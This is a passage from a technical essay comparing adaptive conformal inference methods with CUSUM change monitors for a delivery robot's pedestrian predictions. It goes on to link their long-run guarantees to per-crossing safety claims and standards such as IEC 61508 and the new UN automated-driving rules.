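A larger step size shortens all of these bursts. With γ = 0.05, ACI can miss three times in a row from a level of 0.1 and 23 times from a level of 1. But ACI's miss probability varies even when nothing has changed, as *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) also notes, and a larger step size increases this variation. For a well-calibrated robot in dry weather, the standard deviation of the miss probability rises from about 1.5 percentage points with γ = 0.005 to 4.7 points with γ = 0.05. If γ is above 1.2, a single miss at any level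 makes the disc infinite, and ACI becomes the cheating recipe with its misses spread out.

### A similar limit for the monitor

The arithmetic of CUSUM also limits how many misses can occur in a stretch of given length without an alarm.

Take the earlier bet on a miss rate of 0.5, with its multipliers of 5 and 0.556 and its alarm at 1,000. Under CUSUM, the wealth at the start of any stretch is at least 1. If no alarm has sounded by the end, the product of the multipliers over that stretch must be below 1,000. In logarithms,

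1.61 × misses − 0.59 × hits < 6.91,

which for a stretch of n steps means that

misses < 3.1 + 0.27n.

Like ACI's limit, this one holds on any data, provided the robot stops at the alarm. A bet on a rate of 0.2 gives a limit of 8.5 + 0.145n instead. The table shows the most misses each limit allows, with γ = 0.005 for ACI.

| Length of stretch | ACI, from level 0.1 | ACI, from any level | CUSUM, bet on 0.5 | CUSUM, bet on 0.2 |
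|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (10 steps) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 seconds (100 steps) | 31 | 100 | 29 | 23 |
| 1 minute (600 steps) | 81 | 262 | 163 | 95 |

The monitor's limits are tighter over short stretches, and they don't depend on what happened before. Topping up the wealth prevents a run of successes from allowing more failures later, so three minutes at a red light make no difference to a monitor that watches a disc of fixed size. ACI does better over long stretches because its excess of misses over the 10% rate can't grow beyond a fixed limit. With the monitor, the bet on 0.5 may never raise an alarm at a steady miss rate of 26%, and the excess then grows for as long as the robot runs.

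### The same shift under both methods

For an ordinary change in the weather, an idealised calculation is more useful than a worst case. Suppose that at some step the miss rate of the old 7 cm disc jumps from α = 0.1 to p and stays there. Assume that misses are independent, that ACI has plenty of calibration data and starts at a working level of 0.1, and that the true miss rate is always p/α times the working level. CUSUM has a threshold b of 1,000 and a wealth of 1 when the shift begins, and its bets assume the correct new miss rate, p. Both methods follow their average behaviour.

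ACI settles when the true miss rate is back at 0.1. If p = 0.5, the miss rate is five times the level, so the level has to fall to 0.02. Each excess miss lowers it by γ, and the total is

(0.1 − 0.02)/0.005 = 16 excess misses.

For a general p, the total is α(p − α)/(γp). The simplified model of Gibbs and Candès gives the same answer. Its excess miss rate starts at 0.4 and is multiplied by 0.975 at each step, so the total is 0.4/0.025 = 16. The total depends only on how far the level has to move, so it is also 16 in the earlier example where the miss rate started at 17%.

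For the monitor, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

D = p ln(p/α) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − α))

per step. The alarm therefore comes after about ln(b)/D steps. Since each step contributes p − α excess misses, the total before the alarm is (p − α) ln(b)/D.

| | Miss rate jumps to 0.5 | Miss rate jumps to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level ACI has to reach | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| ACI's excess misses in total | 16 | 10 |
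| Growth per step, D | 0.511 | 0.044 |
| Steps until CUSUM's alarm | 14 | 156 |
| CUSUM's excess misses before the alarm | 5 | 16 |
| ACI's excess misses in the same number of steps | 5 | 8 |

The ranking reverses because excess misses and evidence of a shift grow at different rates as the shift gets larger. For a small shift, the excess misses per step are proportional to the size of the shift, while D is roughly proportional to its square. A shift half as large causes half as many excess misses per step but takes about four times as long to detect, so about twice as many occur before the monitor detects it. ACI adjusts its level slightly after every outcome without first having to detect a change, and a smaller shift requires a smaller total adjustment. With these settings, the two methods allow the same number of excess misses, roughly 12, when the miss rate jumps to about 24%.

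With the large shift, the monitor's advantage comes entirely from stopping. As the last row of the table shows, ACI also has about five excess misses over the first 14 steps. Its other 11 come later, while the robot with the monitor is standing still. The monitor therefore loses its advantage if stopping is dangerous or the fallback controller is no better.

That row also applies if the robot uses ACI's discs while a monitor counts the misses of the old 7 cm disc. The robot then has about five excess misses before it stops in the first case and eight in the second, and neither method alone does better. But the robot also stops for the smaller shift, which ACI could have handled.

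These figures depend on the settings. A threshold of 864,000, which gives an average of at least one day between false alarms, raises the monitor's figures to 11 and 31, and the two methods are then equal at a miss rate of about 36%. Doubling γ halves ACI's figures to 8 and 5. The monitor's figures also depend on its bet, because nobody knows the new miss rate in advance. A monitor that splits its wealth equally over ten bets, one of them right, would have about 7 and 21 excess misses with the original threshold. A monitor with a single bet on 0.5 tends to lose wealth at a miss rate of 0.2 and would raise an alarm only by luck.

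### Guarantees for every stretch of time

Supporters of the adaptive approach can answer the complaint about bursts by requiring good performance in every stretch of the run as well as over the whole. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, do this by tuning the step size as the data come in. Their method, DtACI, runs eight copies of ACI side by side, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and uses a weighted average of their levels. Each copy adjusts its level according to whether its own disc would have contained the pedestrian.

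DtACI reduces the weight of copies with high pinball loss. Let θ be a copy's level and β the highest level at which the disc would still have contained the pedestrian. The loss is α(β − θ) after a hit and (1 − α)(θ − β) after a miss, so a disc that is far too large also incurs a loss. At every step, DtACI also redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all copies, so that a copy with a large step size that did badly in dry weather can quickly become dominant in the rain.

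Gibbs and Candès bound the average loss over any stretch of a chosen length, which they set at 500 steps. This average exceeds that of any comparison path of levels by at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the length, and the other grows with how much the path moves. If the distribution of β is smooth enough, the result also bounds how far coverage is from its target within the stretch. Unlike the earlier Theorem 4.2, it doesn't require a Markov chain, a fixed forecaster or prior knowledge of how fast the environment changes.

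The constants are too large to limit a burst, however. For 500 steps, one part of the bound is at least 16/√500, or 0.72. A correctly calibrated disc has an average loss of 0.045, and no level between 0 and 1 can have a loss above 0.9. Even in the ideal case, the bound would need a stretch of at least 160 million steps, about six months of walking, to keep the root-mean-square gap in coverage below five points. (The theorem also requires a step size above 1 among the copies, which their experiments didn't include.)

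The simulations are more encouraging. In one, the mean of a normal distribution alternated between −0.075 and 0.075 in the first and last thirds of the run and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the middle third. DtACI raised its step size soon after the large shifts began and lowered it again afterwards. AgACI, an earlier scheme by Zaffran and colleagues that weights old and recent losses similarly, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it. The method of Bastani and colleagues hardly adapted. When nothing changed, the other two methods did slightly better than DtACI. The plots show coverage gaps averaged over 100 trials and smoothed over 50 steps, so they don't show the longest run of misses.

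With fixed settings, DtACI's average miss rate may settle slightly away from α, though Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples. The argument that ACI can miss at most 23 times in a row also doesn't apply to DtACI, because the level it uses is an average over copies that respond to different hits and misses.

A stretch of 500 steps may be the wrong length, since a robot could need good performance over both two seconds and ten minutes. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers all lengths at once. Its method, SAOCP, starts a new copy of a quantile tracker at every step. Each copy's lifetime is proportional to the largest power of two that divides its starting step number, so most copies run briefly and a few run for a long time. The number of copies active at any moment grows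 only logarithmically with the running time. The radius in use is again a weighted average, with weights set by a betting scheme that favors copies with lower losses than the averaged radius.

Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that, over every stretch of k steps, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed radius for that stretch by at most the order of D√k, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the largest possible error. To show why it helps to have a bound for every stretch, they give an example in which the scores equal 1 in the first half of the run and 100 in the second. No single radius suits both halves, so doing nearly as well as the best fixed radius for the whole run is a weak guarantee.

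But many misses can occur even when the loss is small. If every error is exactly 7.0 cm and the disc has a radius of 6.9 cm, every step is a miss, yet the excess loss over 100 steps is only 9 cm. That is well within the bound, which is of the order of 500 cm when errors can reach 50 cm. Bhatnagar and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, bounds on regret and bounds on coverage don't imply each other. They prove a separate coverage result for SAOCP, but it applies to the whole run. In tests on time series and image classification, they report better coverage in local windows and smaller sets than with existing methods.

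For a robot, the loss may be the better measure, since a miss by a millimetre is harmless. But a bound of this order still allows a second of dangerous misses. If we ignore constants and logarithms, ten consecutive misses of 17 cm each would stay within it.

### The price of a tighter count

Another way to restrict bursts is to keep the running count of misses close to αT. Gui and colleagues require the count to stay within κT^(1 − β) of αT at every T and on every sequence, so a larger β means a tighter limit. ACI with a fixed step size satisfies this with β = 1, because its limit doesn't grow with T. The earlier square-root limit corresponds to β = 1/2. On independent data, the smallest regret a method can guarantee is of order √T for any β up to 1/2, the same as without a limit, and of order T^β for larger β. At β = 1 the regret is proportional to T, so the average gap in coverage doesn't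 shrink to zero.

The method that achieves the best rate uses split conformal prediction, but outputs the full space if one more miss would break the upper limit and the empty set if one more hit would break the lower one. In simulations of 250,000 steps, these interventions added almost no regret at β = 0.3, but at β = 0.7 the added regret grew roughly as T^0.7. ACI with shrinking steps and the same guarantee had higher regret at all three values of β tested.

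At β = 1/2, however, the longest permitted burst grows as the robot runs. With κ = 1/2, the value in most of these simulations, the number of misses may be up to 95 above or below target after an hour. Going from the lower limit to the upper one takes about 210 misses in a row, or 21 seconds. After a day, the burst can last more than 100 seconds.

The method is also slow to adapt to rain, because most of its calibration data are errors from an hour of dry weather. If the number of misses is on target when the rain starts and four discs in ten then miss, the limit first takes effect after about half a minute and 95 excess misses. After that, the robot often needs infinite discs. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine a strict limit on misses with good coverage at individual steps when the distribution drifts.

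*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a running quota that allows at most αt misses, rounded down, after every step t. The motivating example is a workshop that can correct one mistake for every ten parts it inspects and can't use future corrections early. With α = 0.1, the quota allows no misses in the first nine steps, so those prediction sets have to contain every possible outcome.

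Even with independent data and a known distribution, the quota requires larger sets, because perfect sets would exceed it by chance. Liu measures the price as the total extra size over T steps and finds three rates, under conditions on how set size varies with the miss rate:

- log T, if only the total at a final step known in advance matters, so that the method can plan to use up its quota exactly then;
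- T^(1/3), if the expected total has to stay low at every step, so that the method must always hold some quota in reserve;
- √T, if one looks back over each run and picks the step at which the total was worst.

All three grow more slowly than T, so the extra size per step tends to zero. In a test on Californian house prices, ordinary ACI exceeded the quota in every run, by up to 12 misses. Liu added a guard that issues the full set whenever another miss would break the quota. This removed every violation and lengthened the intervals by 2.9% with one forecaster and 4.1% with another. The test data were in random order, so these increases are for data without a shift.

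A quota that accumulates does not prevent bursts. The robot that issues the whole pavement for 54 minutes and the empty set for six complies with the quota at every step, because the misses it was allowed but didn't use in the first 54 minutes remain available for the last six. Liu states that the constraint doesn't imply coverage in a rolling window. One of the methods in the paper incidentally limits bursts, because it keeps the unused quota below about t^(1/3) + 5. That limit allows 42 misses in a row after an hour and 111 after a day.

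On arbitrary data, a method also cannot guarantee both a strict limit on misses and small sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares online methods with the shortest fixed interval that would have achieved the target coverage. If a method keeps its average length within a given factor of that interval's length, it must make several times αT misses on some sequences. The multiple depends on the factor and on the range of interval lengths in the problem. ACI can guarantee its limit on misses only because it may issue infinite sets.

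The robot could enforce a rolling limit directly by issuing an infinite disc whenever another miss would exceed the limit. How often it would do this depends on how close the limit is to the number of misses expected by chance. If misses are independent at 10%, a limit of three misses in any ten steps would require an infinite disc on about one step in twenty, or every two seconds. A limit of ten in any twenty would require one on about four steps in a million and would still prevent the long bursts. If the robot stops when it has no path, this looser rule is a crude form of detect-and-stop monitoring.

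### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The idealised calculation predicts that the better method depends on the size of the shift. Published results can't confirm this because researchers use different measures for the two methods. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani report the longest run of misses in their work on PID control, while Timans and colleagues report the number of steps until an alarm.

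A direct test would run these methods on the same recorded walks: ACI at several step sizes, DtACI, SAOCP, a CUSUM monitor with several bets, and ACI combined with such a monitor. The recordings should contain both sudden and gradual shifts, with known dates, that raise the old disc's miss rate to between 15% and 50%. They should also include quiet spells like the wait at the red light, which should hurt ACI but not affect the monitor.

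The experimenter would tune every method to lose the same amount of working time, when nothing has changed, to false alarms or discs too large to plan with. Otherwise a small step size or a low threshold could decide the result. After each shift, the experimenter would mainly measure the excess misses up to recovery or stopping and the largest number of misses in any one second. Averages would hide the rare long bursts, so the experimenter would need to run the test thousands of times and report on the worst 1% of runs.

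Recorded walks can't show how pedestrians react when a robot stops in front of them, so a second round of testing would need a simulator or a closed course. It would also measure how much working time each method loses after a shift. The ranking of the methods could still depend on how many seconds the operator would let the robot stand still to avoid one miss.

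## From a long-run average to a claim about one episode

Claims in a safety case are about harm per trip, per task or per hour, so a count of misses per second is only a starting point. Safety standards rely on averages, so critics who make the common objection that ACI controls only a long-run average need to explain what is wrong with this particular average.

### What the standards measure

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, measures failure in two ways. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, it uses the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For a system that has to act more often or continuously, like the robot's collision avoidance, it uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. In the 2010 edition, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels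 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten demands, or fewer than one per 100,000 hours. The highest requires fewer than one in 10,000 demands, or fewer than one per 100 million hours.

These figures are averages over time and, implicitly, over a population of identical devices in the operating conditions the engineers analysed. A 1% probability of failure on demand applies to tomorrow's demand at one plant only if that plant and that demand are typical. The figures also cover only random hardware failures. For design faults, including software faults, IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing methods instead of a failure rate. A forecaster whose training data contained no rain has a design fault, which a calculation of hardware failures would not cover.

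UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but does not set an acceptable level of risk. Developers state their own claims and track safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim no longer holds. ACI's record of misses could be one of these indicators.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries passed identical rules in two votes, under agreements from 1958 and 1998. It also reports that the responsible working party's secretary expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, whereas WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about one month after adoption. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists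 the version under the 1958 agreement as UN Regulation No. 185. Like UL 4600, the rules centre on a safety case. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft prescribed no single performance metric.

The rules do require a vehicle to pose no unreasonable risk and, as WAM reports, to drive at least as well as a competent human. Regulators could apply this benchmark to crash rates over millions of kilometres, which are also averages, or to a single situation, by asking whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft in the spring, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date for the next version.

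The fair objection to ACI therefore concerns what its average covers. A failure rate under IEC 61508 predicts failures on future demands, so it requires evidence that those demands will resemble the ones analysed. ACI requires no such evidence because its average is a count over one run, in which later hits make up for earlier misses. The scale is also very different. With α = 0.1 and ten steps per second, ACI aims for 3,600 misses per hour, so a system would reach even the lowest integrity level only if fewer than one in 360 million of those misses led to a dangerous failure.

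### From one step to a whole crossing

Suppose an episode is a five-second crossing of 50 steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%.

Lindemann and colleagues limit the chance of any miss in an episode by dividing the allowed chance equally among the steps (the union bound). For a 5% limit over 50 steps, this gives α = 0.05/50 = 0.001 per step. If misses were known to be independent, α could rise only to 0.00103.

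ACI works badly with such a small α. At γ = 0.005, a single miss lowers the level from 0.001 to −0.003995, and each hit raises it by only 0.000005. The level needs 799 hits to get back to zero, so even with unlimited calibration data, the robot's discs are infinite for about 16 crossings. With 999 calibration walks, the disc becomes finite only when the level is back at 0.001, after 999 hits or about 20 crossings.

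This can happen even in unchanging weather with perfect calibration. Misses still come once every 1,000 steps on average, and about 45% of discs are infinite in an idealised calculation.

A smaller step size avoids the infinite discs but lets more crossings fail in a row. The table assumes a starting level of 0.001. Its last column also assumes unlimited calibration data and one miss in each failed crossing.

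| Step size γ | Level after one miss | Calibration walks needed for a finite disc after that miss | Crossings in a row that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.0040 | no number is enough | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00090 | 1,110 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00099 | 1,010 | 106 |

For any of these step sizes, the long-run share of failed crossings is at most 5%, because a crossing fails only if there is at least one miss. But an engineer can get the same result with far less data.

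### Updating once per crossing

The robot can treat each crossing as a single step of ACI. The score of a recorded walk is then the largest error over its 50 steps. The robot picks one radius for the whole crossing, records a failure if the pedestrian leaves the disc at any step, and updates the level afterwards. The target failure rate is now 5% of crossings instead of 0.1% of steps.

The proof of the long-run guarantee carries over, because it uses only the level and a record of hits and misses. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.05, the number of failed crossings among the first J is at most

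0.05J + 11.

One failure lowers the level to about 0.045, and 22 calibration walks are enough to keep the disc finite.

The drawback is that ACI reacts more slowly. The radius stays the same during a crossing, and a crossing with 50 misses counts the same as a crossing with one. If rain lowers the right level from 0.05 to 0.01, ACI reaches the new level only after eight more failed crossings than the target allows. A sudden deterioration could make 11 crossings fail in a row.

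The 5% is also still a share of crossings, not the chance that the next one fails. Suppose every twentieth crossing passes a school, where the errors in predicting children's movements are so large that the robot always fails, and the other 19 always succeed. The share of failures is exactly 5%, so ACI makes no lasting change to the level. The guarantee holds even though the crossing after the nineteenth success is certain to fail.

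Without further assumptions, the long-run share implies that someone who picks a crossing at random from the log has about a 5% chance of picking a failed one. This may satisfy an insurer who covers all the crossings, but a parent outside the school is concerned with the crossing there, which was not picked at random.

To use the share as the next crossing's chance of success, the engineer has to assume that this crossing will resemble the earlier ones. If all crossings were exchangeable, split conformal prediction would already give a 95% chance of success, and the engineer would not need ACI.

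### A guarantee for a share of the history

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) word their claim with this limit in mind. They apply ACI to a safety filter, a component that overrides a robot's main controller when an action looks dangerous. Their filter, ACoFi, uses a learned value function that assigns each situation a number meant to be positive while the robot can still avoid failure. Before each action, ACoFi predicts this value, subtracts a margin, and hands control to a learned backup controller if the result is too low. ACI adjusts the margin according to how often the prediction was too high by more than the margin.

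By the theorem, the resulting lower bound on the next value holds for at least a fraction 1 − α of the history, up to an error that shrinks as 1/T. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and say it does not certify the backup controller as safe. The guarantee concerns the learned value, not the distance to a real obstacle. If the value function assigns a safe value to a dangerous position and does so again one step later, ACoFi records no error.

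They also claim that, in the long run, the constraint holds on at least a share 1 − α of the steps under the main controller. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits errors as a share of all steps, because those errors could all occur under the main controller. In their second experiment, with α = 0.2, the backup controller was in charge for 424 of 1,000 steps on average. The theorem allows about 200 errors in 1,000 steps, and if they all occurred under the main controller, they would make up about 35% of its 576 steps.

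The experimental results were much better than the theorem guarantees. In the first experiment, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times per run while avoiding two obstacles. With α = 0.2 and about 600 steps per run, the theorem allows roughly 125 errors. The learned value fell below its safety threshold on average in 0 to 2.4 steps per run, depending on how strongly random disturbances affected speed and steering. A filter with a fixed threshold averaged 1.2 to 4.8 such steps.

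The second experiment used a harder navigation task with camera images and 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Controller | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Filter with fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

ACoFi was clearly safer than the fixed threshold by this measure, although both filters kept the car from reaching most of its goals. The relevant figure for a claim about one run would be the share of runs with no unsafe steps, because an average of 19.9 could mean about 20 unsafe steps in every run, or 199 in every tenth run and none in the rest.

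Huriot and colleagues also suggest keeping the adapted margin from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. They describe this as benefiting the whole deployment rather than a single task. More of the risk then comes in the early tasks, which is acceptable in a simulator but harder to justify when the robot is moving among real pedestrians.

### Calibrating on whole runs

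The whole-walk score also works without ACI. If new and recorded walks are exchangeable, 19 recordings are enough for a 95% chance that a new crossing has no miss, whereas the union bound requires 999. This probability, too, is an average over calibration sets.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) run the finished system N times from independent starting states drawn from the deployment distribution and count the k runs that end in failure. Their theorem states that the probability that a new run is safe follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1.

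The proof has a gap because it uses a miss rate chosen after counting the failures, while the standard conformal result requires a rate fixed in advance. But an engineer can still safely use the low quantiles of this distribution as confidence limits, because they equal the Clopper–Pearson limits, a classical and valid lower bound for a proportion.

The experiment simulated a car overtaking on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters that differed only in their random starting weights and calibrated each with α = 0.06. The failure rates were 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22%. The filter with the highest failure rate had the largest safety margin. They think it handed control to the backup controller so early that the controller faced situations missing from its training. So a miss rate of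 6% for a filter's predictions doesn't imply a failure rate of 6% per run, and a wider margin can make the system less safe.

A combination of all five filters failed in two of the 50 trials. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 12%. To show a rate below 5% with the same confidence, an engineer would need at least 59 runs without a failure. The result would apply to later runs only if their starting states and surroundings came from the same distribution as those in the test runs.

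The robot can break this condition by its own behaviour. If it drives closer to people after each successful test, they may start to walk differently. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, allow for this kind of shift. In each round, the robot carries out one fixed plan many times and computes a radius q from the recorded walks. (They call a round an episode, although it consists of many trips.) The radius for the next plan must be at least

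q + β × (largest change in the control input),

where β limits how far a change in the robot's actions can move the pedestrian during a run. A bold change of plan therefore requires a larger safety margin.

Their theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ over the recorded walks, the next plan keeps the required distance throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α. This is a claim about a single trip, as a safety case needs, and it holds under four main conditions:

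- someone knows how strongly the robot and the pedestrian respond to control inputs and to each other, so that β is a true upper limit;
- the first plan already meets the target;
- new runs differ from recorded ones only because the plan has changed;
- the planner can find a path that respects the larger radius.

Reaching the confidence level also requires more data. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recorded runs, the robot must use roughly the 94th percentile of the errors instead of the 90th. With fewer than 150 runs, there would be no finite radius.

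In one simulation, a car and a pedestrian interacted for 50 steps, with 1,000 runs per round. The pedestrian moved away from the car, and the forecaster did not account for this. The radius shrank over the rounds and settled near 0.78, while the share of walks inside it stayed at 90% or more. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the extra term, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan had stopped changing. In the other simulation, a drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1, but every method tested, including those without the extra term, completed every run without a collision. This shows that the method can become less cautious over time, but not that the extra term prevents collisions.

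The 95% confidence applies to each round separately, so over 20 rounds the chance of at least one invalid radius could reach 100%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the analogous problem for data that accumulate over time. Its method keeps the risk of a whole sequence of prediction sets below the target at all times, with one overall confidence level, though the sets are more conservative when data are scarce. For shifted data, the method needs the exact importance weights, the ratios that the robot lacks when it turns a corner.

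None of this covers rain, because the robot doesn't cause it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) defines the ideal goal as a limit on the probability of a violation under the deployment distribution, which may differ from the one that produced the recordings. This is the right claim for a single trip, but proving it from recorded data requires an assumption that connects the two distributions.

### Bounds that grow with the length of the run

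Another way to guarantee safety for a whole episode is to prove it for short stretches and combine the results. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) does this for simulated driving in which conditions such as traffic density change between episodes but not within them. The system forecasts the conditions, surrounds the forecast with a conformal uncertainty region, and predicts a conservative lower bound on the gap to other vehicles over the next n steps. It then carries out only manoeuvres that keep this bound above a safety margin for all conditions in the region.

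If the region misses the true conditions with probability at most α, and the predicted limit on the gap fails at each step with probability at most q, the chance of a violation within n steps is at most α + nq. For a run of T steps, Tomashevskiy adds up the blocks and gets

⌈T/n⌉ × (α + nq),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.05, q = 0.01 and blocks of ten steps, the bound is 0.15 for one second and 0.75 for a five-second crossing. After seven seconds it exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. To limit the risk of a five-second crossing to 5%, α + 10q must be at most 0.01.

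Conditions stay constant during an episode, so α needs to be counted only once. This tightens the bound somewhat, to α + Tq, or 0.55 for the crossing, but the bound still grows with every step. Growth alone is not a defect, because a limit on failures per hour also grows when converted to a longer mission. The difficulty is that the starting values have to be extremely small.

The theorem's premises also need support. It assumes conformal coverage of the conditions, although the method is meant for environments that change from episode to episode. It also assumes that the predicted limits are valid for every set of conditions in the region, and that the planner finds an acceptable manoeuvre. If the planner finds none, the system uses emergency braking, which the theorem doesn't cover.

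In simulations of merging traffic where conditions changed in about 30% of the transitions between episodes, the collision rate was 17.52% without protection, 6.72% with a fixed constraint and 0.21% with the full method. Leaving out the conformal calibration raised the full method's rate to 2.03%, so the calibration seems to matter. The simulations used only three random seeds per learning algorithm. The tables are also inconsistent. In a summary, the average collision rate for merging is 14.76% without protection and 1.88% with it, but the detailed merging results average 11.76% and 0.34%, which are the same figures the summary lists for a different road layout.

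### What a detector adds to the argument

Unlike ACI, a monitor leaves the original calibration in place, so the robot can keep a whole-crossing guarantee as long as conditions are unchanged. The monitor's task is to limit how many crossings take place after they have changed. This leads to an argument with four premises:

1. In unchanged conditions, a crossing fails with probability at most v.
2. A harmful change begins during any given crossing with probability at most c.
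3. After a harmful change, the robot makes at most m crossings on average before it stops, counting the one in which the change begins.
4. The stop itself, or a false alarm, causes a failure with probability at most s per crossing.

The chance that a crossing falls between a change and the stop is then at most cm, and the chance of failure is at most

v + cm + s.

Suppose rain begins once every ten hours of operation, or 7,200 crossings, and lasts for an hour. If the robot stops within two crossings on average, cm is 1/3,600, or about 0.03%. Without the monitor, the robot would make 720 crossings in each spell of rain, and 10% of all crossings would use discs that are too small, so the monitor removes nearly all of this risk.

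It does little for the crossing in which the rain begins, though. If errors are normally distributed and the rain doubles them, even the best possible monitor needs the 17 steps calculated earlier. A disc that misses on 0.1% of steps in dry weather misses on 10% in such rain, so the chance of at least one miss in those 17 steps is 83% if misses are independent. The argument works because such crossings are rare, and it would fail where conditions change every few minutes.

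False-alarm theory doesn't establish any of the four premises. Calibration on whole runs can support the first. The second needs records of how often conditions change, which don't exist for changes that have never happened. The third needs an upper bound on m for every change that could matter, including changes that barely affect the monitor's score, and detection-delay theory doesn't provide one. The fourth depends on where the robot is when it stops.

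ACI could play the same role in the argument if someone could put an upper bound on the number of crossings it needs to recover from a change. The excess of 11 failed crossings gives such a bound for a single change that occurs while the level is at its target, but it allows 11 pedestrians to be affected where a good monitor might allow one or two. The bound is higher if an easy period has raised the level before the change.

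### When a long-run claim is the right one

Some harms don't depend on which crossing they happen in. Suppose a miss only makes the robot brake hard, which wears its tyres. At eight hours a day, the robot makes about 105 million predictions a year. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, ACI guarantees that the number of misses is at most 10% of that total plus 21. The owner can plan the tyre budget from this figure whatever the weather, and a probability for each crossing would add little. The same holds for wasted energy or brief delays, as long as the total harm is proportional to the number of misses.

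The allowance above the target matters more when a single event is serious. For a run that starts at the target level, the allowance is (α + γ)/γ, which is always more than 1. If ACI counted fatal collisions instead of misses, its guarantee would permit at least one collision beyond the target, regardless of the target or step size. This allowance is negligible for tyre wear but could exceed the entire acceptable number of deaths.

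Averages matter more for a fleet, because its operator and the regulator are responsible for the total. According to The Korea Herald, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. The new UN rules require continuous monitoring of vehicles in service, so long-run figures for whole fleets will exist. If all 8,000 vehicles ran ACI with the robot's settings, total misses could exceed the target by at most 168,000, or 21 per vehicle.

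This limit is no tighter, relative to the number of predictions, than the limit for one vehicle. A storm or a faulty software update could make all the vehicles fail at once, which is the worst case. The fleet average could also hide a neighbourhood where most of the failures occur. A regulator would have to ask for separate figures by place and weather, and ACI guarantees those only if it keeps a separate level for each.

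Fleets have a clearer advantage in gathering evidence for a claim like those in IEC 61508. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per 100,000 hours, an operator needs about 300,000 hours without one, assuming a constant rate and independent failures. One robot working eight hours a day would need more than a century, while 8,000 vehicles driving continuously could finish in 38 hours, though they might encounter only dry conditions in that time.

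## Whether the assumptions hold in deployment

Data that a fleet collects in 38 hours of dry weather provide little information about rain. Adaptation and monitoring are meant to cover that gap, but they depend on their own assumptions. A conformal test martingale requires the data to be exchangeable until the shift occurs. ACI and any monitor that counts misses require observed outcomes, preferably with little delay. The robot also needs a safe action to take when its discs are no longer usable.

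### Exchangeable data before the change

Suppose that pedestrians in dry weather swerve once every 50 steps, and that each swerve causes five misses in a row. The miss rate is then exactly 10%, as intended. But the bet on a miss rate of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 5 at each miss. Under CUSUM the wealth is at least 1 when the swerve begins, so by the fifth miss it is at least 3,125, above the threshold of 1,000. The robot would stop every five seconds, although the guaranteed average between false alarms was at least 100 seconds. Under ACI, the working level falls by 0.0225 during each swerve, the next 45 hits restore it, and the long-run bound still holds.

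Monitors that test the expected loss at each step, like the one by Timans and colleagues, don't assume exchangeability but have the same problem. Just after a swerve begins, the chance of a miss really is above 10%, so the alarm is formally correct but useless to the operator.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how a conformal test martingale behaves on real data, using a design they had fixed before the first run. Three large pretrained models forecast the next 96 values of a series. The models never change, but a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for updating estimates from noisy observations, learns online to correct their forecasts. The monitor ranks each of the filter's errors against the previous 250 and spreads its wealth over 19 payoffs. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, which on exchangeable data should limit the chance of any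 false alarm to about 5%. After an alarm, the wealth resets to 1, and the filter adapts faster for 50 steps and partly resets its estimate of its own uncertainty, in case of drift.

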